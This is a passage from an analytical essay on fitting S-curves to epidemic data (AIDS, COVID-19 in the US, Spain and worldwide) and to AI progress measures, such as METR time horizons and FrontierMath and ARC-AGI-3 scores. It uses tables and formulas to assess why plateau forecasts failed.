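There was already evidence against such a low ceiling. Nishiura describes a survey from the late 1980s that estimated the number of people with HIV at five times the forecast's total number of AIDS cases. Many of them had not yet developed AIDS, because the disease takes years to appear. Japanese forecasts have used a distribution of this delay with a median of about eight and a half years. The 1987 cases therefore came largely from infections several years earlier, and a curve fitted to AIDS cases alone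 could not account for the people infected since then.

Back-calculation estimates past infections from AIDS cases and the distribution of times from infection to illness, then projects future cases from those infections. Rothenberg (1993) reports in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* that the statistician Ron Brookmeyer used this method in 1991 to predict a plateau in new cases until 1995. New cases grew by less than 5 per cent a year from 1992 to 1995, so the prediction was roughly right.

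### Forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths

In March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for each American state. Its first model fitted cumulative deaths with the error function, an S-curve whose slope is a normal bell curve. Like Bregman and Langmuir's forecast, it assumed that the decline would mirror the rise. If precautions kept infections level or reduced them only slowly, a symmetric curve would predict too few deaths after the peak.

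*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked the forecasts against reported deaths. The table shows how often the one-day-ahead forecasts succeeded.

| Date of reported deaths | States inside the 95% interval | States below it | States above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
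| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

For the first model, between 51 and 76 per cent of states fell outside the interval, when about 5 per cent should have. More recent data did not reliably help. For 31 March, 45 per cent of states fell within the intervals published two days ahead, compared with 33 per cent for those published one day ahead.

The intervals from the revised models in April contained the actual values for far more states, mainly because they were much wider. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts, which were usually too low from 17 April until the end of the month. IHME then made a major revision that narrowed the intervals, and for 2 May the actual values for more than half of the states again fell outside them.

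These results are strong evidence that IHME understated its uncertainty, but weaker evidence about the effect of the symmetric curve. Marchant and colleagues treated the model as a black box and tested forecasts no more than four days ahead. On 30 March most of the misses were overestimates, and on 31 March most were underestimates. Such a quick reversal seems more likely to come from irregular daily reporting than from a wrong long-term curve. The underestimates in late April are consistent with deaths falling more slowly than a symmetric curve would predict, but they don't establish the cause.

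### A forecast for the whole world

Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 cases reported up to 16 June 2020, when the worldwide count was 8.04 million. They then used the curve's ceiling in Prophet, a forecasting program, to project the rest of the curve. They forecast 14.12 million infections in total, with active infections (cumulative cases minus recoveries and deaths) peaking in late October.

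The forecast ceiling was only 1.8 times the latest count. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, cumulative cases had already passed the inflection point. Early fits usually show a similar pattern, which also appeared in Sandberg and colleagues' contagion simulation.

One step in the method could also make ceilings too low. If a fit indicated that the fastest growth had already passed, Wang and colleagues set the date of maximum cumulative cases just 20 days after the latest data, which leaves little time for a slow decline.

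In September 2021, Sandberg and colleagues wrote that cases had already reached at least ten times the forecast total. They attributed some failures of such forecasts to poor government decisions and to second and third waves, which a single S-curve cannot represent.

The forecast total was also less than 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Even allowing for the many unreported infections, a shortage of susceptible people could hardly explain such a low ceiling. Cases would have stopped there only if precautions had kept working. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast assumed a full logistic curve and that changes in government action or public cooperation could cause further peaks.

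*Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method* fitted both logistic curves and a version of the SIR model to national data up to September 2020. The logistic curves generally forecast smaller epidemics. The forecast total therefore depended on the choice of model, though the comparison does not show which model was more accurate.

Curve fitting was only one source of error in pandemic forecasts. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) also blame poor data, a lack of transparency and groupthink, among other causes.

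### An infection model with confinement

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* whether a slowdown in cases before the peak shows that a peak is coming. They added confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Infected people infect others at rate β when everyone is free to move, and they recover or die at a combined rate m.

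As long as only a small part of the population has caught the disease, the number of active infections grows at the rate

g(t) = β s(t) - m, where s(t) = (p + q exp(-(p + q)t)) / (p + q)

Here t is the time since confinement began, and s(t) is the share of susceptible people who are not confined. This share starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). If β times the final share is less than m, infections eventually peak and decline. If it is greater, growth slows to a lower exponential rate, which lasts until susceptible people run out. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not show that the epidemic is coming under control.

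*Predictability* (2020), a longer version of the paper, gives β = 0.425, m = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 a day as typical values from the Spanish fit. With these values, confinement slows the growth of infections by about 95 per cent, from 40 per cent a day to 2.2 per cent, but does not stop it. The doubling time rises from 1.7 days to 31 days.

The next table shows the formula's results for three values of p, with the other inputs unchanged. It gives active infections as a percentage of the first row's figure for the same day.

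| Rate of leaving confinement, p | After 18 days | After 60 days | After 120 days | Day of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 100 | 100 | 100 | no peak from confinement |
| 0.003 | 94 | 47 | 12 | 87 |
| 0.001 | 92 | 32 | 4 | 54 |

After 18 days, the first two cases differ by only 6 per cent, even though one epidemic will peak and the other will keep growing. Increasing β by little more than 1 per cent would close the 6 per cent gap.

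### The fit to Spanish data

Spain closed its schools and universities on 11 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown on 14 March. Castro and colleagues treated 11 March as the start of confinement and fitted their model to active cases from 1 to 29 March. Their Bayesian fit gave a range of possible courses for the epidemic.

The model fitted the observed cases well, but the 95 per cent range of its forecasts ran from an epidemic that flattened out to one that kept growing exponentially. Confinement brought the epidemic under control in 26 per cent of the forecasts and only slowed it in the rest. Even among the forecasts with a peak, the date of the peak varied widely.

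The peak came around 18 April. On 30 March, the day after the last reading in the fit, the government had closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and Castro and colleagues think this may have played an important part in stopping the growth. Their forecast was for the earlier restrictions, and nobody can know what would have happened under them, so the date of the peak doesn't show that the 74 per cent was wrong.

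A logistic or Gompertz curve fitted to the same data would have correctly predicted a peak, but only because these formulas always produce one. Castro and colleagues point out that these curves cannot represent an epidemic that control measures slow but do not stop, or a plateau lasting months like the one Spain had that summer.

Data from after the peak were of limited help. Castro and colleagues refitted the model to data up to 18 April and then up to 9 May. The fits had narrower error ranges, but actual cases departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. The estimated date for active cases to fall below 1,000 was centred on the end of October, with a spread of around three months.

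### A test with error-free data

To find out whether bad data caused the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues used their own equations, with the typical Spanish values, to generate complete, noise-free data for an artificial epidemic. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, the forecasts still varied widely. The fit gave a 3 per cent chance that confinement would stop the growth, although in this epidemic it could not.

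The test shows that small differences in parameters lead to large differences in the forecast, but not that perfect data would be useless. A probability of 3 per cent is much more decisive than the 26 per cent from the real data. The fitting method also had to estimate the noise, and its prior rules out an estimate of zero, so even with 30 readings exactly on the curve, the estimate would be about 2.6 per cent. The parameters are therefore better described as weakly identified than as unidentifiable.

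### Why more data did not always help

The uncertainty in Castro and colleagues' forecasts did not shrink steadily as they added more days of data, whether the data were Spanish or artificial.

One reason is the threshold between controlling an epidemic and only slowing it. If everything except p is known and p is between 0.006 and 0.012, the epidemic keeps growing whatever the exact value. If more data narrow the range to between 0.002 and 0.004, p is known more precisely but the outcome is less certain, because infections peak after 62 days at the lower end and confinement never stops their growth at the upper end. In the Spanish fits, forecasts also varied more for regions closer to the threshold.

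Small errors in the estimated growth rate also compound. If the estimate is one percentage point a day too high, the forecast is 7 per cent too high after a week and 82 per cent after 60 days. More readings can reduce the error, but only if the growth rate follows the same rule throughout. After Spain closed non-essential businesses, earlier readings described conditions that no longer applied, so adding them to a fit could make the estimates look more precise without making them more relevant to the new conditions.

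### When epidemic forecasts are useful

S-curves have worked better for outbreaks that were already past their peak. Sandberg and colleagues report good retrospective fits to Chinese outbreaks, and cite earlier studies that found such fits reliable only once new cases had peaked. Castro and colleagues agree that these curves can describe a single outbreak well if it ends because it is lastingly controlled or because too few susceptible people remain. These results support using an S-curve to summarise one wave, but they don't rule out another.

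Short-range forecasts are also more reliable than forecasts of the final total. Rothenberg describes five extrapolations from the early to mid-1980s, some of them logistic, that predicted between 185,000 and 324,000 cumulative AIDS cases by the end of 1991. A later count for that period was 230,941, so the forecasts ranged from 20 per cent too low to 40 per cent too high. Forecasts from less data could have much larger errors. When Rothenberg extrapolated the cases recorded up to 1984 to the end of 1992, a straight line gave 11,068 and an exponential gave 9.3 million, compared with a provisional count of 284,840.

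*Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) presents a simple way to give short-range forecasts intervals that better reflect their uncertainty. For each American county, the researchers used the largest relative error in their forecasts over the previous five days as the margin for the next one. They report that these intervals contained a high proportion of outcomes without being unreasonably wide. The method doesn't require a known ceiling, but it relies on recent errors being a good guide to the next ones, which becomes less likely the further ahead the forecast goes.

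A useful forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If a warning of many deaths persuades people to stay at home, the deaths may never happen. Rothenberg argues that preventing an epidemic matters more than predicting it correctly. On this view, the 74 per cent chance that Spain's first measures would fail was a reason to tighten them, and the later peak does not count against the forecast.

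A reassuring forecast could cause more cases than it predicted by encouraging people to relax. There is little evidence that this explains the failures described here. Nishiura says that specialists criticised the AIDS projection immediately and that it had little effect on public health in the United States. IHME's forecasts reached White House press conferences, but people usually die of COVID-19 weeks after catching it, so a forecast published on 30 March could not have changed the number of deaths on 31 March, when the counts for two-thirds of the states fell outside its intervals.

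## A plateau fitted to AI task lengths, and the results that followed

Companies release stronger AI models every few months, so forecasts that AI progress will level off can soon be checked against new data. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau might be near. They fitted a logistic curve to a widely cited measure of AI progress and put the curve's inflection point in June 2025. A model tested later in February 2026 scored more than three times the curve's ceiling.

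### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. For most tasks, the length is the average time that experienced professionals took when they succeeded.

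Each model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its success rate p to the length of the task t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a typical β of 0.86 would complete 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks and 20 per cent of ten-hour tasks. This is also a logistic curve, in the logarithm of task length, but it describes one model at one moment and gives no evidence about whether progress is levelling off.

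Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Extended forward, the line reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about mid-2029.

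### Why METR did not date a plateau

Kwa and colleagues report that a straight line and a hyperbola fit the horizons poorly, while an exponential has an r² of at least 0.96. They discuss the logistic curve in an appendix but give no fit. They write that its early part looks very much like an exponential and that, with no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

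Ge and colleagues cite an Appendix D.1 and say that METR estimated an inflection point far in the future and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. But in the current version of METR's paper, the discussion of alternative curves is in Appendix H.1, which gives no inflection date and does not rule out a plateau.

METR repeats its reasoning on the web page where it posts new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is loosely worded, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would fit about as well as the exponential. METR also gives a better reason, which is that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes". As the algebra of early readings predicts, such data identify the ceiling only weakly.

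### The fitted S-curve

Ge and colleagues used METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve by minimising the squared error in minutes. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so the data extended five and a half months past it. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential.

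They also proposed an explanation for a coming slowdown. Since late 2024, companies have trained models to reason step by step before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview. Ge and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models had stopped improving quickly by then and that reasoning kept overall progress going. Their second model therefore multiplies two factors:

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

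The base capability b and the reasoning capability r each follow a logistic curve in the release date d, and r counts only for models that reason. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. In the fit, b reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

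Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, because 15 AI models were too few to set any aside for testing. Their curves had more parameters than METR's, and they say that comparing the errors was unfair because the fits minimised different quantities. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, but they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible too and that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile.

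The later version, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract has the same modest aim, with an added call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The original title, a question, suits the evidence better, because a plateau can be compatible with the data even if growth is still exponential.

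### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Most of the difference between 27.4 and 339.9 comes from how the curves were fitted. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 20 per cent error in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds about a hundred times as much to the total as a hundredfold overestimate of GPT-2's 2 seconds.

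A fairer test fits both curves by minimizing squared error in minutes. On METR's published values for these models, the best exponential then has a mean squared error of roughly 75, so the logistic curve's advantage shrinks from a factor of twelve to less than three. Some of the remaining advantage comes from the logistic curve having three parameters instead of the exponential's two.

Ge and colleagues' other results also show that error in minutes is a poor guide to the shape of growth. They tried a version of the two-factor model in which both factors grow exponentially. Setting γ2 to zero turns it into a single exponential, so it should fit at least as well as one. But its error was 2,874.7, more than eight times that of METR's exponential, because they fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks rather than to the horizons in minutes.

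Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's uncertainty grows with the horizon. For its original tasks, METR (2026) gives 95 per cent intervals of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each upper end is four or five times the lower end. Minimising squared error in minutes gives the two estimates equal weight, as if they were equally precise, although the second interval is about forty times as wide.

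The logistic curve also fits the older models badly. A curve with the reported inflection date and a similar error in minutes puts GPT-4's horizon at less than a tenth of METR's estimate and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth. These underestimates barely affect the error in minutes because the horizons are so short.

If growth is logistic, the doubling time should get longer, which is the check Udny Yule applied to the American population forecast. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time got shorter, from 196 days for the whole series to 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithms of the task lengths would therefore probably have had no finite ceiling.

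The curve reflected a slight slowdown in growth among the last few models. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon on the original tasks rose from 94 to 173 minutes in seven months, a little less than a doubling. Noise in two or three measurements could easily produce such a slowdown. When METR re-estimated the models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, growth between o3 and GPT-5 was considerably faster than on the old set.

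The two-factor model has a different weakness. Its reasoning factor depends on models released over 14 months, and the estimated inflection point is more than six months after the last release. Ge and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for that date. As in the epidemic forecasts, the formula guaranteed an inflection point.

To support the two-factor model, they also prove a theorem about products of logistic curves, but the theorem leaves out the "1 +" in the model's formula. Without that term, the percentage growth rate is highest at the start and falls as each factor passes its inflection point, so it can never rise. In the fitted model, it can rise while reasoning takes effect, as it did for METR's horizons, and the theorem does not cover that case.

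### The implied ceiling and the next models

Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling of their logistic curve, but it is twice the fitted value at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which puts its ceiling at a little over 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached more than four-fifths of that.

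Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the ceiling before the paper appeared. METR added it to its results on 19 December 2025. The model's horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, though the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' list of models ends just before that model.

The table shows later results alongside the older exponential trend. The first three estimates and their intervals come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column starts from o3's horizon of 121 minutes on the newer tasks and doubles it every seven months.

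| Model | Date | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Seven-month doubling (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 | not given | 6.0 |

These horizons are not strictly comparable with the data behind the logistic curve. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched testing software. These changes raised o3's horizon by 29 per cent and GPT-5's by 55 per cent, and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

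The ceiling is still too low after allowing for the change of tasks. Raising it by 55 per cent, the largest increase for any re-estimated model, gives about 5.4 hours. That is less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon and near the very bottom of its interval. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least three times as long as the raised ceiling.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people does not explain the plateau forecast's failure either. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error shared by all the tasks would move the ceiling and the later horizons together. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

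The seven-month exponential was also too low, giving less than half the measured horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The two-factor model would have been similarly low because it follows METR's exponential until July. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled about every four months. This partly supports Ge and colleagues' warning that forecasts from the exponential were fragile, although they suggested the forecasts would be too high rather than too low.

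In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander ranks their curve first among premature forecasts of levelling off, ahead of repeated underestimates of solar power. His criticism of the single logistic curve is fair. The two-factor model is harder to judge, because its plateau was not due until the second half of 2026.

### Why exponential growth may still end

Growth past one proposed ceiling does not rule out a higher one. If growth were logistic with a ceiling of 120 hours, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would be only 10 per cent below the initial exponential. That shortfall would be too small to detect in METR's data, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the estimate to five times the estimate.

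Kwa and colleagues also discuss several specific reasons to expect a change of pace. The computing power used to train the leading models grew at least ten-thousandfold after GPT-2, and they doubt that companies can keep expanding it so quickly. They expect this to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the difference. Training models to act over many steps may have given a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, although they think such training is more likely to speed up the trend. Progress could also become faster if AI takes over more of the research.

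*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January estimates, makes a similar argument. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the extra speed to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part, so the post predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. This forecast could be wrong, but people can check its proposed mechanism against spending, whereas Ge and colleagues' single curve takes its ceiling from the shape of the horizon data alone.

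The newest results do not settle the matter. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, when the two-factor curve should have been levelling off. But models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

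### Fits that grow faster than an exponential

The shortening doubling time has led some people to fit curves that speed up without limit. A hyperbola has the form

h = A / (t1 - t)^q

and becomes infinite at the date t1. An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to complete every task a human expert can, however long, would have one by definition. They expect the long-run trend to be faster than exponential if anyone ever builds such a system.

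An exponential fits METR's horizons better than a hyperbola when both curves are fitted the same way. When both minimised errors in the horizon itself, the exponential's error was about half the hyperbola's, and the exponential also did better when both fits used logarithms. In 2025, a hyperbolic fit appeared to have only about a sixth of the exponential's squared error. That comparison had the same flaw as the one between 27.4 and 339.9, because the hyperbola minimised errors in the horizon and the exponential minimised errors in its logarithm.

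The date t1 is as hard to estimate from early data as the ceiling of a logistic curve. On a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before t1, so a forecaster can estimate t1 by extending the decline to zero. On the newer tasks, METR gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The midpoints of those two periods are about six months apart. At that rate of decline, the doubling time would have reached zero around January 2026. The same calculation using the doubling times for the whole series (196 days) and for models since 2023 (131 days) gives mid-2028.

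These calculations are rough and use overlapping periods of the same data, but the dates they give for an infinite horizon differ by two and a half years. The earlier date has passed, and METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the following month. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well, and a slightly better fit would be weak evidence of acceleration.

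### When the tests run out of long tasks

The measured horizon could also flatten because the tests contain too few long tasks. To measure a horizon of 20 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all of them, the data show that its horizon is long but give only a rough idea of its length. Stronger models would then get similar results, and their measured horizons could level off while their abilities kept improving.

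METR's tests reached this point in 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer, and people had been timed on only five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 60.6 hours, already reflected the shortage of long tasks.

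Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which goes on to say that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update's new tasks are much longer, and some are more open-ended. They help METR distinguish between strong models, but each change of tasks can also shift the trend, as it did in January. A forecaster who joins old and new results into one series could mistake that shift for a change in AI progress.

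Growth rates can also differ between kinds of task. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against applying METR's doubling time to everyday work, which is messier than a test with automatic scoring. It doesn't establish a plateau, because task length was still growing over those four months.

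### An inflection point depends on the scale

Even with perfect measurements, the date of an inflection point would depend on the units, because changing from minutes to log-minutes changes which period has the fastest growth. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve has an inflection point in minutes, but its logarithm rises more and more slowly from the beginning, so it has no inflection point in log-minutes.

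The inflection point can fall at very different horizons depending on whether we measure growth in the horizon or in its logarithm. Suppose the logarithm follows a logistic curve, taking the horizon from 1 second to a ceiling of 1,000,000 seconds, or about 278 hours. The logarithm rises fastest halfway up, when the horizon is 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. The horizon itself keeps accelerating until it reaches about 110 hours. Two forecasters could therefore look at the same curve and disagree about whether progress had been slowing since the 17-minute mark or was still speeding up at 100 hours.

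Existing measures of AI progress differ in this way. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. The two patterns are compatible if each additional point on the index multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. If the index's growth slowed slightly, the horizon could still gain more hours each year than the year before.

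The straight line may not last either. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes a METR investigation published in November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't always mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

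On METR's original tasks, the frontier time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 29 minutes in October 2024, a little over fivefold in 19 months. It then rose tenfold, to 289 minutes, in the next 13 months. If Fithian is right about difficulty, the second stretch was harder and the models still covered it faster, so their progress sped up by more than the time horizons indicate.

Anyone who forecasts that AI progress has passed its inflection point therefore has to specify the scale used to measure it. A ceiling on the time horizon is easier to compare across units, because a horizon that stops rising in minutes also stops rising in log-minutes. But some scales create a ceiling themselves, such as test scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent.

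## Forecasting when AI benchmarks reach a known ceiling

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to different models to compare them. No model can score above 100%, so a forecaster seems to know the ceiling in advance. This should make the forecast much easier, because the forecaster would only have to estimate when scores will reach that ceiling.

### Log-odds

With K fixed at 100 per cent, a logistic curve for the score p has only two unknown parameters:

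p = 1 / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Dividing the share of problems solved by the share unsolved, and taking the logarithm, gives

ln(p / (1 - p)) = r(t - t0)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which are -2.9 at 5 per cent, 0 at 50 per cent and 2.9 at 95 per cent. If the scores follow a logistic curve, their log-odds rise along a straight line, as in Griliches's method for hybrid corn, and cross zero at t0. Two scores from different dates determine the line, and extending it gives a date for any score below 100 per cent. The line never reaches 100 per cent because the log-odds there are infinite.

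Knowing the ceiling, K, makes early readings far more informative. In the earlier example with readings at t = -4, -3 and -2, an error of 5 per cent in the last reading moved the estimated inflection point by 0.9 time units. A forecaster who knew K could convert the readings at t = -4 and t = -2 to log-odds, as fractions of K, and draw a straight line through them. The same error would then move the estimate by only 0.12. This method still assumes that scores follow a logistic curve, which a maximum score of 100 per cent doesn't guarantee.

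### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3 per cent that month, or three of the 48.

In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* reported that the system of the same name had solved 23 problems, or 48 per cent. The log-odds of the score had risen from -2.71 to -0.08 in ten months. At that rate, the score would reach 97.6 per cent (log-odds of 3.69) in July 2027.

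Models set several records between those two dates. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 per cent in January 2026 (Longform, *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem*, 2026), and its successor reached 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The table compares these records with the line through the first and last readings.

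| Date | System | Score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 16% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 24% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 35% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected problems) | 72% |

The line fits the first ten months well, and a least-squares fit to all six readings gives nearly the same date, June 2027. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, about ten months before the line's forecast date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 per cent, and Vellum, a software company's blog, reproduces the unrounded figure.

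Chance could account for part of the error. The first score is based on three solved problems, and a score of two or four would have moved the forecast by about two months in either direction. If we treat the 48 problems as a random sample of problems of this kind, a range of two standard errors either side of the July 2027 forecast runs from about November 2026 to the spring of 2028, which still excludes September 2026.

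The scores also come from different kinds of system. AI co-mathematician sets several agents to work on a problem in parallel and has them review the results. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 19 per cent on its own. Leaving AI co-mathematician out and stopping at GPT-5.4 Pro would hardly have changed the forecast. But a line fitted only to Google's models would have been flat, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 19 per cent.

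OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but the results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't suggest that this gave the model an unfair advantage. It solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI has access to and 55 per cent of the rest, a difference that Epoch AI says is not statistically significant.

Epoch also changed the test while scores were rising. In November 2025 it let models produce ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. This would tend to make the early scores too low by comparison, which would make the line too steep and the forecast too early, so it can't explain a forecast that was too late. Epoch made a much larger change in June 2026, when it replaced or removed many of the problems.

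### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. On 24 July the foundation reported 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A straight line through the log-odds of those two scores reaches 62.7 per cent at about the end of August, and GPT-6 Astra got that score on 3 September.

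Other simple extrapolations would have done much worse than the log-odds line, which gave 66 per cent for 3 September. Adding the same number of percentage points each day would have given about 40 per cent, and exponential growth would have given about 120 per cent.

This forecast required less extrapolation than the one for FrontierMath. It extended the observed rise in log-odds by less than a third, over about five weeks. The FrontierMath forecast had to extend the rise by 1.4 times its observed size, over more than a year.

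The forecast's accuracy also depends on which of two scores counts as the outcome. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure comparable with other models. OpenAI reports 99.9 per cent for the same model, a result the foundation got on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The line would not have reached 99.9 per cent until February 2027, so against that score the forecast would have been more than five months late.

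### Ceilings below 100 per cent

A problem with a wrong reference answer can make a perfect score impossible. In January 2026, Epoch found an error in the statement of one of its public problems, which several models had solved correctly as printed. If enough problems have such errors, the highest attainable score is well below 100 per cent.

Many FrontierMath problems contained errors. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* says that earlier estimates put the error rate at 7 to 10 per cent. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), was 42 per cent. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The other 31, or 62 per cent, were already sound.

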